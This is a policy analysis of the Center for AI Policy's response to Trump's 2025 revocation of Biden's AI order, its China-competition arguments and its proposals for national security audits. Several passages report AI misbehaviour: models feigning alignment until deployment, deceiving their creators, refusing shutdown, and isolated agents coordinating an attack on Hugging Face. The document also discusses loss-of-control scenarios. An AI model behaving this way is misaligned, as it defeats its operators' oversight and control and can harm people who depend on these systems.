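# Jason Green-Lowe and the Center for AI Policy on the Trump administration's change of AI policy, 2024–2025

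## Biden's AI order, its revocation and CAIP's response

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was a small, nonpartisan advocacy group in Washington that spent about two years urging Congress to require safety testing of the most capable AI systems. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, was a lawyer who, according to his CAIP biography, had more than a decade of experience as a product safety litigator and nonprofit compliance counselor and taught a course on AI governance. CAIP wanted binding federal rules and put little faith in companies' promises. In April 2025 it published a model bill. Jakub Kraus, who wrote CAIP's newsletter, summarized the bill in *AI Policy Weekly #77* as a plan for independent verification, hardware security requirements and a dedicated federal oversight body.

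Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, was the closest thing to such rules in federal policy. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which made American "dominance" in AI the aim of federal policy. CAIP had expected the revocation and had begun courting the new administration well before the inauguration. Over the following months it recast its case for safety testing as a matter of national security and competition with China.

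### What the Biden order required

Biden's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, most of which assign studies, guidelines and pilot projects to federal agencies. The main obligations on AI developers are in section 4.2, where Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defense, to demand information from any company developing or intending to develop a "dual-use foundation model". The definition covered large general-purpose models that could perform, or be easily modified to perform, tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Biden's three examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading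 human control through deception.

A company in this position had to report its training plans, how it protected the training from intruders, who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how it guarded them. It also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. NIST, the federal standards agency, was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any results they had on four dangers: biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

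Biden's order provisionally used computing power as a proxy for danger. The reporting requirement applied to a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

Section 4.2 imposed only reporting requirements. It set no standard that a model had to meet and gave the government no power to hold back a model that tested badly, so even in full force the order did much less than CAIP wanted from Congress.

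### What ended and what survived

Trump cancelled the order hours after taking office, in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which revoked dozens of Biden's orders. It justified the revocations with a general complaint about "deeply unpopular, inflationary, illegal, and radical practices" throughout the government. The administration's specific objections to the AI order appeared in the press later that week. O'Brien and Parvini (2025), in *Trump signs executive order to cull Biden AI policies*, quoted the administration's view that Biden had imposed "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" that would stifle private innovation and threaten American technological leadership.

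Axios reported that agencies had already carried out much of the order before it was revoked, and that the requirement to share safety test results was gone. *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next*, by David Robusto of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that lobbies on AI policy, explains that the rule to establish this reporting was still only a proposal. The Commerce Department issued it in September 2024, and the Biden administration left office without publishing a final version. It also never finished a second rule, which would have required American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. Trump's general freeze on new regulations then stopped both. On Robusto's account, the changes of 20 January removed a legal mandate and a draft regulation more than a working system of oversight.

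Much of Biden's AI policy survived the revocation. Agencies had already published the reports he asked for, so Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties nonprofit, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the order's work was complete "whether or not it's rescinded." The AI Safety Institute, the body within NIST that tested frontier models, relied on older Commerce Department authority and so outlived the order, at least for the time being. The revocation neither cancelled nor enforced the voluntary safety commitments that sixteen AI companies had made to the Biden administration. Trump also left in place Biden's January 2025 order on data centers and their energy supply. Frazier (2025), in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, thought Trump might have kept it because he wanted the industry to grow.

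Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025) made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave Trump's advisers 180 days to write an AI Action Plan toward that end. The advisers also had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets the rules for how agencies buy and use AI, had 60 days to revise two Biden-era memoranda. The order set no new testing or reporting requirement for developers to replace the old one.

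It was unclear what the review would lead to. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* described three possible outcomes: Trump might keep the Biden measures that supported American leadership and remove the burdensome ones, repeal everything and start again, or repeal everything without replacing it. Eric Gastfriend, ARI's executive director, called the new order a "placeholder" in MacKenzie's press release *Trump Issues AI Executive Order*. This was useful to groups like CAIP because they could still try to influence the plan before it was written.

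### The forecast of November 2024

On 7 November 2024, two days after the election, CAIP wrote in *The AI Safety Landscape Under a New Donald Trump Administration* that it expected Trump to "radically scale back" the executive branch's efforts to define good practice for the AI industry and to concentrate on American competitiveness.

Trump had promised to repeal Biden's order, and the Republican platform called for AI development based on "free speech and human flourishing" in its place. CAIP worried mainly that the AI Safety Institute's testing of models before release might suffer or stop altogether, leaving ad hoc promises by companies as the main form of governance. It conceded that there was "certainly room to improve" on the order, but warned that "a careless or hasty repeal" would make safety testing less consistent and less rigorous. Judging by that wording, CAIP could have accepted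 a careful repeal that established a better testing regime.

CAIP also expected national security and economic competition with China to become central themes of AI policy, with more attention and money for military uses. It did not know whether Trump favored a "Manhattan Project" to speed up AI development, but it thought he would cut the paperwork for new military projects and direct funds toward work that looked promising for American dominance.

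CAIP saw the influence of Trump's allies in the technology industry behind all this. Vice President-elect JD Vance supported open-source AI and feared that large companies would capture their regulators. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wanted minimal regulation, and Peter Thiel, another investor, put competition with China ahead of safety. Elon Musk, the exception, believed that government should regulate AI like any other technology that might endanger the public, and he had recently endorsed Senate Bill 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing of the largest AI systems. CAIP noted hopefully that Trump had praised Musk in his victory speech.

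Much of this came true within eleven weeks, though predicting that a president will keep a campaign promise deserves only modest credit. The expectation about companies' promises was still accurate in June 2026, when Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that the administration, under a newer AI order, was still relying on developers' voluntary cooperation and had set no mandatory safety requirements. The hope about Musk proved the least accurate. O'Brien and Parvini thought the passage on ideological bias in Executive Order 14179 echoed his complaint about "woke AI", but nothing in the order reflected his support for safety testing.

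### The states and the order of December 2025

CAIP also predicted that states and foreign governments would regulate faster as Washington withdrew. Companies would then face a "complex patchwork" of requirements, and a long absence of federal rules might raise their total cost of compliance. This was partly an argument for CAIP's own program, since companies that disliked following many different sets of rules would have a reason to ask Congress for a single one. CAIP did not oppose state laws in the meantime. It had campaigned for California's Senate Bill 1047 and condemned Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of it.

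The administration agreed that state laws formed a patchwork but drew the opposite conclusion. Congress tried and failed twice in 2025 to override state AI laws, first in the summer's budget bill and then in the annual defense bill (*AI Policy Newsletter*, 2025). On 11 December 2025, Trump acted without Congress by issuing Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). In its opening section, he complained of a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that he said was hardest on start-ups. He also said that some states were forcing ideological bias into AI models, citing Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, and that some were regulating beyond their borders.

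The order worked through several agencies at once:

- The Attorney General was to form a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws in court.
- The Secretary of Commerce was to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, and states on it would lose access to certain leftover federal broadband funds.
- Other agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to their discretionary grants.
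- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to explain when federal law on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state rules.

In December 2025, Trump asked for a proceeding to consider a federal reporting requirement for AI developers that would override state requirements, although in January he had revoked an earlier federal requirement as a barrier to innovation. He also told his advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would override conflicting state laws, except those on child safety, data center infrastructure and states' own purchases of AI.

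California had the most to lose because it had enacted more AI regulation since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). California's Democratic attorney general and Florida's Republican governor both objected to the order. A year later, the order had created pressure but had not settled the law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) described the situation at the end of November 2026. The FTC had proposed a statement that federal regulation would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflicted. Colorado had replaced its law in May with a weaker, notice-based one, before any court ruled on suits from the Justice Department and Musk's company xAI. Congress had still passed nothing. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would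 have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, incident reporting and third-party auditing. One of its sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, was rewriting it so that stricter state laws would stand.

CAIP was right that state regulation would become a central issue, but it did not foresee that the federal government would try to suppress it. It is harder to establish whether Washington's withdrawal caused the states to act. Colorado passed its law in 2024, and California's record of regulation goes back much further. The European Union had approved its AI Act in May 2024, so Trump did not cause that part of the patchwork either. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, lent support to CAIP's explanation. In EPIC's *Executive Order Outlines Concepts of Plan for AI Regulation* (2025), she argued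 that states regulate because they see the harms of AI and see Congress failing to act. However, she was blaming Congress, which had been failing to act since before the new administration took office.

### Courting the new administration

The statements that followed the wary November forecast were warm. When Trump named the investor David Sacks his "AI and crypto czar" on 5 December 2024, Green-Lowe called him "an experienced and thoughtful tech entrepreneur" with the expertise and curiosity for the job. In the same Center for AI Policy press release, six weeks before the inauguration, he was already emphasizing security. He looked forward to "common-sense AI policies" that would keep America an innovation hub while protecting national security and essential infrastructure. Roll Call's *Sacks seen bringing 'on the ground' experience to AI's global challenges* (2024) reported similar praise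 from technology groups and from Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican.

Green-Lowe went further on 23 December, after Trump picked Michael Kratsios to run the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and Sriram Krishnan to advise on AI there. In the *CAIP Statement on Michael Kratsios and Sriram Krishnan* (2024), he praised both men's experience and wrote that the appointments signaled a "commitment to an even-handed approach to AI policy." That is hard to reconcile with CAIP's forecast, seven weeks earlier, of minimal federal oversight. In support, he cited the two men's careers in government, investing and large technology firms, which show competence but are little evidence that they would be even-handed.

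CAIP's gentler tone toward Trump's appointees looks deliberate, because the group was not usually polite. That autumn Green-Lowe had written of the "dangerous and unquenchable craving for power" of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and in January 2025 he told readers of The Hill that Congress had "dropped the ball" on AI safety. CAIP most likely softened its tone because it was a small group with no influence over the new White House and needed officials there to take meetings and read its letters.

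CAIP's reaction to the revocation itself is harder to determine. Green-Lowe's page on the group's website lists an essay on tricking AI models into unsafe answers on 13 January and one on Stargate, a $500 billion data center venture, on 23 January, with nothing in between. The page lists only pieces on that website that carry his name, and CAIP had other staff and a weekly newsletter, so the gap doesn't prove that the group made no comment. Its known response consists of the November warning and several later actions. In a memo of 28 January, it posed five questions for Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for Commerce Secretary. In February it protested reported layoffs at the AI Safety Institute. In March it commented on the AI Action Plan, and on 18 March it sent OMB a letter with suggestions for implementing Executive Order 14179, which followed the revocation.

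### How others took the repeal

Some groups condemned the repeal outright. Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office under Biden, called it "payback to Silicon Valley billionaires" in a statement released by the Center for American Progress on the day of the repeal (*CAP's Alondra Nelson Condemns Dangerous Repeal of AI Executive Order*). She asked whether it had been too much to expect developers to be open about their safety testing. EPIC (2025) called the repeal "irresponsible" and part of an "all-gas, no-brakes approach" to AI. It also disputed the administration's main premise, arguing there was no evidence that basic transparency and reporting had held back the spread of AI.

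ARI looked for common ground. In its release on the repeal, MacKenzie's *Trump Repeals Biden AI Executive Order*, Gastfriend spoke of "a strong foundation for Trump to advance American AI policy," which he traced to Trump's first-term AI order, and named national security as the area to watch. Reeve Givens likewise told MeriTalk that agencies' work under Biden's order had been largely in line with Trump's first-term priorities. CAIP's tone was closest to ARI's, but CAIP wanted to require much more of developers than the reporting duty Trump had just removed.

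Supporters of the repeal had several complaints about the Biden order. Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, said in the Washington Examiner's *Trump reestablishes AI Wild West with executive order* (2025) that the order gave agencies closed-door access to powerful models, which let them press developers for "fixes" before release. He called it an attempt "to encode censorship into AI from the start." The order offers some support for this claim, since its definition of red-teaming includes the search for "discriminatory outputs." But discrimination was not among the four dangers on which companies initially had to report, and section 4.2 gave officials no authority to order changes to a model. Cochrane's charge therefore depends on agencies using informal pressure, which is possible but cannot be proved from the text.

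The objection about legal authority is stronger. Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group quoted in The Washington Times (2025), praised Trump for "preserving the proper limits of presidential emergency powers," and Robusto noted that some Republicans in Congress thought the Defense Production Act was the wrong law for collecting this information. CAIP could easily have agreed, since it had argued in June 2024 that Congress would need to expressly delegate authority to an AI safety regulator. A statute of the kind it wanted would have met the objection.

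*Trump's Big, Bold AI Gamble* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, described the Biden order as a "top-down, one-size-fits-all measure" that threatened to stifle innovation and invited large firms to capture their regulators. Bob Gourley, a former chief technology officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency, argued that most of AI's problems require "an ability to innovate faster." Their case was helped when the Chinese company DeepSeek, on the day of the repeal, released a model that it described as on par with OpenAI's. Neither these critics nor EPIC measured the burden the order had imposed. Its reporting duty applied only to companies training the very largest models or running huge computing clusters, so it can hardly have weighed on start-ups. The charge of excess better fits the rest of the order, which gave instructions to more than fifty federal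 bodies.

Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, also complained of vague and burdensome rules and expected Trump's framework to be better. He told the Washington Examiner that regulating AI as a category was premature, but that some basic capacity to monitor the top AI labs was "essential for national security." CAIP soon made a more demanding version of that argument to the White House.

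## CAIP's argument about competition with China

On 21 January 2025, the day after revoking Biden's order, Trump announced the Stargate Project, a plan by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank to spend $500 billion over four years on data centers and other AI infrastructure. Green-Lowe responded with an essay on CAIP's website on 23 January, the day Trump signed Executive Order 14179. He argued that an administration intent on beating China had its own reasons to want much of what CAIP wanted.

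### The Stargate essay

At the outset, Green-Lowe wrote that CAIP shared Trump's goal of American dominance in AI but was "skeptical that building new data centers is the key."

Green-Lowe argued that American companies give away much of what they invent. Some publish their software openly, and others guard it so badly that Chinese hackers can reverse-engineer it. The FBI had warned that Chinese agents were often able and willing to steal even the models that companies meant to keep secret. China can therefore acquire American technology within a few months of its invention. If that is right, new data centers improve AI in both countries and leave the gap between them about the same, with the two "racing recklessly forward in tandem." He thought a government that wants to stay ahead should instead widen the gap through better cybersecurity and stronger counterintelligence.

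Green-Lowe took his concrete proposals from CAIP's 2025 Action Plan. The plan calls for the government to bring AI companies and cybersecurity researchers together to discuss good practice, and for Congress to amend the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act so that AI companies must report major security incidents. These are small remedies for such a large problem, and companies would report a theft only after it had happened. Neither measure restricts open publication, which Green-Lowe had named as one of the two main leaks. He may have avoided the issue for political reasons, given Vance's support for open-source AI.

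Green-Lowe also raised a danger that has little to do with China. He quoted the Telegraph columnist Sam Ashworth-Hayes, who thought the implicit goal of the AI being developed in these data centers was to "make humanity obsolete." Sam Altman of OpenAI had said he wanted to build superintelligence, software that far outperforms people at every task. Green-Lowe asked how people would then earn a living, and why anyone should expect kindness from systems trained on a haphazard collection of internet data. He concluded that if the country was going to invest $500 billion, it should make "damn sure that those capabilities remain under Americans' control."

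"Control" has two meanings there. Americans could lose control of an AI system to Chinese thieves or to the system itself. The two dangers need different measures, because security that kept spies out of a data center would do little about a system inside that pursued its own goals.

### Trump's words and Romney's bill

In Executive Order 14179, Trump named "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security" as the purposes of AI dominance. Green-Lowe called these good reasons to seek dominance but added that they "will not occur spontaneously." He linked two of them to CAIP policies. He argued that human flourishing required research on aligning AI with human values, which the first Trump administration had funded through the National Science Foundation, and that national security required action against AI-powered weapons of mass destruction.

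CAIP had developed its interpretation of "human flourishing" six months earlier, when the phrase appeared in the Republican platform. In *How to Advance 'Human Flourishing' in the GOP's Approach to AI* (2024), it noted that Trump had not explained the phrase and suggested two possible sources. One was the Vatican, where Pope Francis had called for "opening the black box" of AI systems. The other was the Chicago School of Economics, whose Nobel laureate James Heckman wanted policymakers to consider health, relationships and freedom as well as financial statistics. CAIP said it "wholeheartedly approves" if Republicans shared these concerns, which it treated as reasons for more alignment research and more transparent AI. It offered no evidence that the platform's drafters had either source in mind, but the interpretation was still useful to CAIP because it let Republican officials support alignment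 research in Trump's own terms.

To protect national security, Green-Lowe asked Congress to revive a bill that Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, had introduced with four colleagues from both parties on 19 December 2024. Its title, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, used the word "dominance" a month before Trump's order did. The bill would have created a review office in the Commerce Department and kept Biden's general threshold of 10^26 training operations. It went further than Biden's reporting requirement by having the office review each covered model before release, including open-source release. Developers would also have had to meet cybersecurity standards, and sellers of advanced chips would have had to check the identity and location of foreign customers.

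The day after the bill appeared, Green-Lowe praised it in *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024). He liked that it combined business-friendly terms (a presumption of approval and a 90-day limit on reviews) with heavy penalties (possible jail time and fines of up to a million dollars a day). The bill came too late for that Congress to pass, and he called it a "blueprint for action in 2025."

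The bill matches only part of the Stargate essay. Its testing standards covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, so a developer would not have had to show that people could keep control of a superintelligent system. Green-Lowe's example of Chinese progress was a DeepSeek model that reportedly needed only 2,000 chips. Even if each chip performed a quadrillion operations every second, they would take about nineteen months to reach the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. The office would probably never have reviewed such a model unless Congress adopted the capability-based revisions that the bill required the Commerce Secretary to consider every two years.

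### The argument before the election

CAIP had been making most of the Stargate essay's argument since the summer of 2024, while Biden was in office, so the essay was not a quick conversion to the new president's priorities. On 1 August, *Cybersecurity Is Critical to Preserve American Leadership in AI* (2024) proposed that AI companies report their security measures against a standard like the one the Pentagon uses for its contractors.

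Two weeks later CAIP published *You Can't Win the AI Arms Race Without Better Cybersecurity* (2024), whose author had just returned from DEFCON, a hackers' conference, alarmed at how cheap break-ins had become. A $20 device could copy an employee's keycard, and a $120 USB drive came loaded with attack software. Researchers had described flaws in six Amazon cloud services that could have let intruders steal or alter AI training data. The Manhattan Project had failed to keep its secrets even though the military ran it in the desert, so CAIP thought it absurd to expect private companies working in the open to do better with "business as usual." It saw little point in inventing better drone swarms if China would steal and adapt them within months. These examples establish motive and opportunity, but none is a case of China stealing a leading American model.

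On 19 August 2024, CAIP added in *You Can't Win the AI Arms Race Without Better Alignment* that secrecy would not be enough. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected whoever led in superintelligence to gain a decisive military advantage. CAIP replied that this holds only if the AI does what its owners want. Companies train their models largely by having reviewers reward good answers, which works tolerably while the reviewers are smarter than the model. A model able to do ten years of military research in a few months would be smarter than its reviewers, and it might pretend to accept their values until it was deployed. An army that asked such a system to hack the enemy might find its own servers under attack, which CAIP compared to a missile exploding on the launch pad.

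So CAIP did not invent the security argument for Trump, but in January it changed how it presented the argument. In August it had recommended its own model legislation, which required third-party evaluations of the most advanced models. In the Stargate essay, Green-Lowe left that legislation out, promoted a Republican senator's bill, and used the president's own phrases.

CAIP's essay on opinion polls, *When Polling Is Ahead of Politicians* (2024), published that October, is harder to reconcile with the endorsement of dominance. It cited a survey by the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that wants a more measured pace of AI development. Half of the voters surveyed favored using America's AI advantage to put strict safety measures and testing in place, while only 23% favored developing AI rapidly to outpace China. CAIP concluded that voters preferred a careful approach over racing ahead "for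 the sake of competing with China." Three months later, it called for strategies to widen the gap between the two countries.

The two positions are compatible on speed. Half the voters chose an option that assumed America had a lead and would use some of it for safety, and better security would protect that lead without making anyone build faster. Tech Newsday's *US voters strongly prefer a cautious approach to AI* reported that 63% of the 1,040 respondents to the same survey wanted to outlaw exporting powerful AI models to adversaries like China, and only 14% were opposed. Time reported on earlier polling by the institute, in which 75% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans wanted US policy to prevent AI from quickly reaching superhuman capabilities.

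The positions are less compatible in their aims. "Dominance" is close to what the 23% wanted, and preferring caution to rivalry does not amount to endorsing it. The poll is also weaker evidence than CAIP suggested, because each option paired a policy with a reason to support it, and more than a quarter of respondents chose neither option.

### What the DeepSeek example leaves out

Green-Lowe's main evidence that China catches up regardless of data centers was DeepSeek, whose new reasoning model reportedly outperformed OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks. According to The Economist, which he cited, DeepSeek used 2,000 "second-rate" chips, compared with 16,000 "first-class" ones for Meta's model.

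The Economist's article, which Al Majalla reprinted as *Chinese AI is catching up, posing a dilemma for Donald Trump*, qualified the figures with "apparently", a word Green-Lowe dropped. The chip count also seems to belong to an earlier DeepSeek model, V3, rather than the reasoning model he was discussing. The Economist gave the chip figures before introducing the reasoning model as a separate release.

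A count of chips is a poor measure of computing power. The total used in training depends on the number of chips, how fast each one works, how much of that speed the engineers achieve, and how long the training lasts. The count also omits the computing used for failed experiments before a successful run and for answering users' questions afterwards. Answering questions was taking more computing because reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. According to Quartz, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that companies would still need big data centers to run AI services at scale. Nvidia, which sells such chips, likewise said that models such as DeepSeek's require "significant numbers" of them, in a statement quoted in *DeepSeek has called into question Big AI's trillion-dollar assumption* (2025).

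The second-rate chips DeepSeek used were also American. Global Neighbours' *China's DeepSeek Proves Limited Resources Are No Barrier to Catching Up* explains that Nvidia designed the H800 for the Chinese market after Washington banned sales of its best chips in October 2022, and that Washington restricted the H800 a year later. DeepSeek's success therefore shows how much skilled engineers could do with limited American hardware, but it is weak evidence that hardware hardly matters.

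The DeepSeek example is even weaker as evidence that secrets were leaking. Green-Lowe repeated a report that DeepSeek had built on "existing open source architectures like Qwen and Llama." Llama came from Meta, but Qwen is a Chinese model family from Alibaba, so only one of the two was an example of an American company sharing its work. If DeepSeek trained its model cheaply because its engineers found better methods, tighter security at OpenAI would not have stopped them. American companies could also copy those methods, because DeepSeek had published its model openly.

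The Economist drew a different conclusion from its own figures. It called Trump's infrastructure announcement "a good start," said the government should clear legal obstacles to data centers, and opposed lifting the ban on chip exports.

### Computing power and the gap in late 2026

Nearly two years later there is better evidence on whether data centers matter. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates the computing capacity of one of China's largest AI data centers. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units visible in satellite images, used the count to work out how much power the buildings could use, and estimated from Huawei's chip sales which chips were inside. They estimated that the data center has the capacity of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.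 SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, has about 14 times as much computing capacity.

China is much closer to the United States in buildings and electricity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) estimated the capacity of China's data centers of all kinds at over 24 gigawatts, against 56 in the United States. China's shortage is in advanced chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projected that Huawei would produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, and attributed much of Huawei's difficulty in catching up to export controls.

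Chinese models have not fallen far behind despite a gap of that size in computing power, so Green-Lowe was right that a large lead in data centers does not by itself produce a large lead in models. Everlyn and colleagues place China "at the frontier of the global model race," and CyberScoop reported early research suggesting that an open Chinese model, GLM-5.2, might match the latest American ones in cybersecurity.

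His explanation for this also gained some support in November 2026. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that the Chinese company Z.AI had fallen behind schedule with its next flagship model, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a more capable one. This is roughly what CAIP would have predicted when American companies closed a leak. But a company can distill a model by sending it questions, without breaking into anything, so a law on reporting security breaches might not have covered it.

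The same article undercuts his skepticism about hardware. Moonshot, another leading Chinese developer, expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to computing power overseas. Chinese companies had been using Nvidia chips in other countries' data centers, so they didn't have to import them. The Commerce Department restricted this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now need a license for use in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The rule also extended license requirements for such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where officials saw a risk of diversion. The Business Times relied on unnamed sources, and Moonshot's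 longer interval is a forecast, but a developer that could easily make do with few chips would have no reason to expect such a delay.

Green-Lowe did not mention export controls in the Stargate essay, though they are the obvious example of a policy that widens the gap without speeding up both countries. CAIP took up their enforcement only in its March comment on the AI Action Plan. The Council on Foreign Relations has since estimated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029.

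### Objections to the race

Some critics reject the premise that Green-Lowe shared with Trump. Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* warns that the mere perception of an arms race is likely to speed up the development of systems that nobody fully understands or controls. MIT AI Alignment, a student group that took part in CAIP's own exhibition for Congress, called the idea of a race that America must win "dangerous" and said that such a race has no winners.

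The history of the argument should also have worried CAIP. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies have used the Chinese threat to resist regulation since at least 2018. In 2024, a website financed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that California's Senate Bill 1047, which CAIP supported, would "let China take the lead on AI." CAIP was trying to use its opponents' best argument to support regulation. This was risky because once everyone agrees on the goal of beating China, any test that delays an American model counts as a setback.

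Transformer also doubts that China is in the race Washington imagines. China's main AI plan does not mention superintelligence or human-level general AI and concentrates on spreading AI through industry, and Beijing has not made a concerted effort to pool the country's computing power. This weakens the case for hurrying toward superintelligence more than it weakens CAIP's case for security, since a government that wants AI for industry also has reason to copy the best models.

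The main alternative to a race is a deal. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, argued that chip controls had slowed China but were "only postponing the inevitable," a world in which both countries have very powerful AI. They wanted Washington to keep competing while negotiating limits on the most dangerous uses, as it had with Moscow over nuclear weapons. Each side could check that the other was keeping its promises by tracking the use of computing power. They thought Trump's taste for deal-making might help, and noted that he had spoken of AI as "the rabbit that gets away." The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that there can be no globally accepted safeguards without China, and that a government that believed its rival was close to superintelligence might preemptively attack the rival's data centers.

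CAIP's best reply was already in its August 2024 essay on alignment, which argued that if nobody can reliably direct an advanced AI system, "it won't matter if China 'beats' us" to it. On this view, safety testing is part of winning, so even an official who cares only about American power should want it. CAIP could add that better security would let a country pause to test its models with less risk that a rival steals them.

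This reply is a good answer to the claim that testing means losing, but it proves less than CAIP needed. It depends on misalignment being severe. A system that is reliable most of the time might still give its owner a real military advantage, and a government could reasonably fear that a rival would get one first. A runaway Chinese system could also harm other countries. Green-Lowe himself feared that people in general would be at the mercy of AI that outcompeted them. If he was right, Americans have a direct interest in whether Chinese developers test their models. That is a reason to negotiate with Beijing, which he did not propose in the Stargate essay.

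## CAIP's March 2025 comment on the AI Action Plan

On 6 February 2025, two weeks after Trump signed Executive Order 14179, the White House asked the public what the AI Action Plan should contain. NITRD, a federal office that coordinates computing research, collected the answers for OSTP. NITRD's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) limited responses to 15 pages, set a deadline of 15 March, and suggested about twenty topics, including export controls, cybersecurity, national security and the explainability of AI models. The administration also complained in the notice that Biden's order had "hampered the private sector's ability to innovate in AI."

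Lynne Parker, OSTP's principal deputy director, said in the White House's *Public Comment Invited on Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) that officials looked forward to "incorporating the public's comments and innovative ideas." NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to Request for Information* contains 10,068 responses, excluding duplicates and submissions that did not answer the request.

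CAIP released its comment on 11 March. It was asking an administration that had just abolished a reporting requirement to create something much stricter.

### Agreement and diagnosis

In the executive summary of its *Response to OSTP RFI* (2025), CAIP quoted the White House notice's claim that "with the right government policies" the United States could secure its lead in AI, and said it "strongly agrees." In the notice, that claim comes directly after the complaint about Biden's order, but CAIP did not mention the complaint.

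CAIP then wrote that the country was not on the path to that future, because today's AI is "fundamentally insecure and unreliable." It said that advanced models give wrong answers, deceive their creators, refuse orders to shut down, and are increasingly willing to coach terrorists and criminals in cyberattacks and the design of biological weapons.

CAIP had put some of this more carefully seven weeks earlier in *CAIP Proposes 2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), addressed to Congress, where it wrote that there were "already examples" of models behaving deceptively and avoiding shutdown. Examples show that such behavior is possible, but they are little evidence of how often it occurs in ordinary use, and the executive summary gives no figures. Later events made the diagnosis look more plausible. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026)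 describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, coordinated a large attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

CAIP based its warning about loss of control on a prediction that AI would come to direct most American weapons, the energy grid and communications. In that case, even a "moderate" failure could cut people off from essential services. CAIP quoted a former OpenAI researcher as saying that the extreme case "could look more like a robot rebellion," and warned that a total loss of control could kill millions. The moderate case is easier to defend because it requires only that the country depend on software that sometimes fails. The extreme case also requires systems that work against their operators and are capable enough to succeed.

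### The audits

CAIP proposed third-party national security audits of advanced AI as the remedy, and made them its "number one priority" for the administration. The audits would help security agencies understand the threats and "verify the security of America's leading technologies." Agencies can learn a good deal about threats by testing models that developers volunteer, but they can't verify the security of all the leading models if any developer is free to refuse.

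CAIP had recently made audits a higher priority. In its January proposals to Congress, outside audits would "ideally" happen, industry groups might carry them out, and auditors would check only that a company was following its own safety plan. CAIP's first request in January was protection for whistleblowers at AI companies, which is not among the six proposals in the March summary.

The executive summary says little about how the audits would work. CAIP gave more detail on 26 March in *The Elite Eight* (2025), a list of AI safety proposals named after a stage of the college basketball tournament. The two documents together still leave a lot open:

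- "Independent experts" would evaluate the models. CAIP did not say whether they would work for the government, private firms or nonprofits, or who would choose and pay them.
- The audits would cover all new models above "a certain capability threshold," which CAIP did not define.
- CAIP named cyberattacks, biological weapons and uncontrolled AI as dangers but listed no tests and no passing score.
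- Security agencies would learn from the results. CAIP did not say whether Congress or the public would see them.
- Developers would have to show that a model was secure before deploying it, which implies that a model that failed would stay off the market. CAIP specified no penalty, appeal or time limit.

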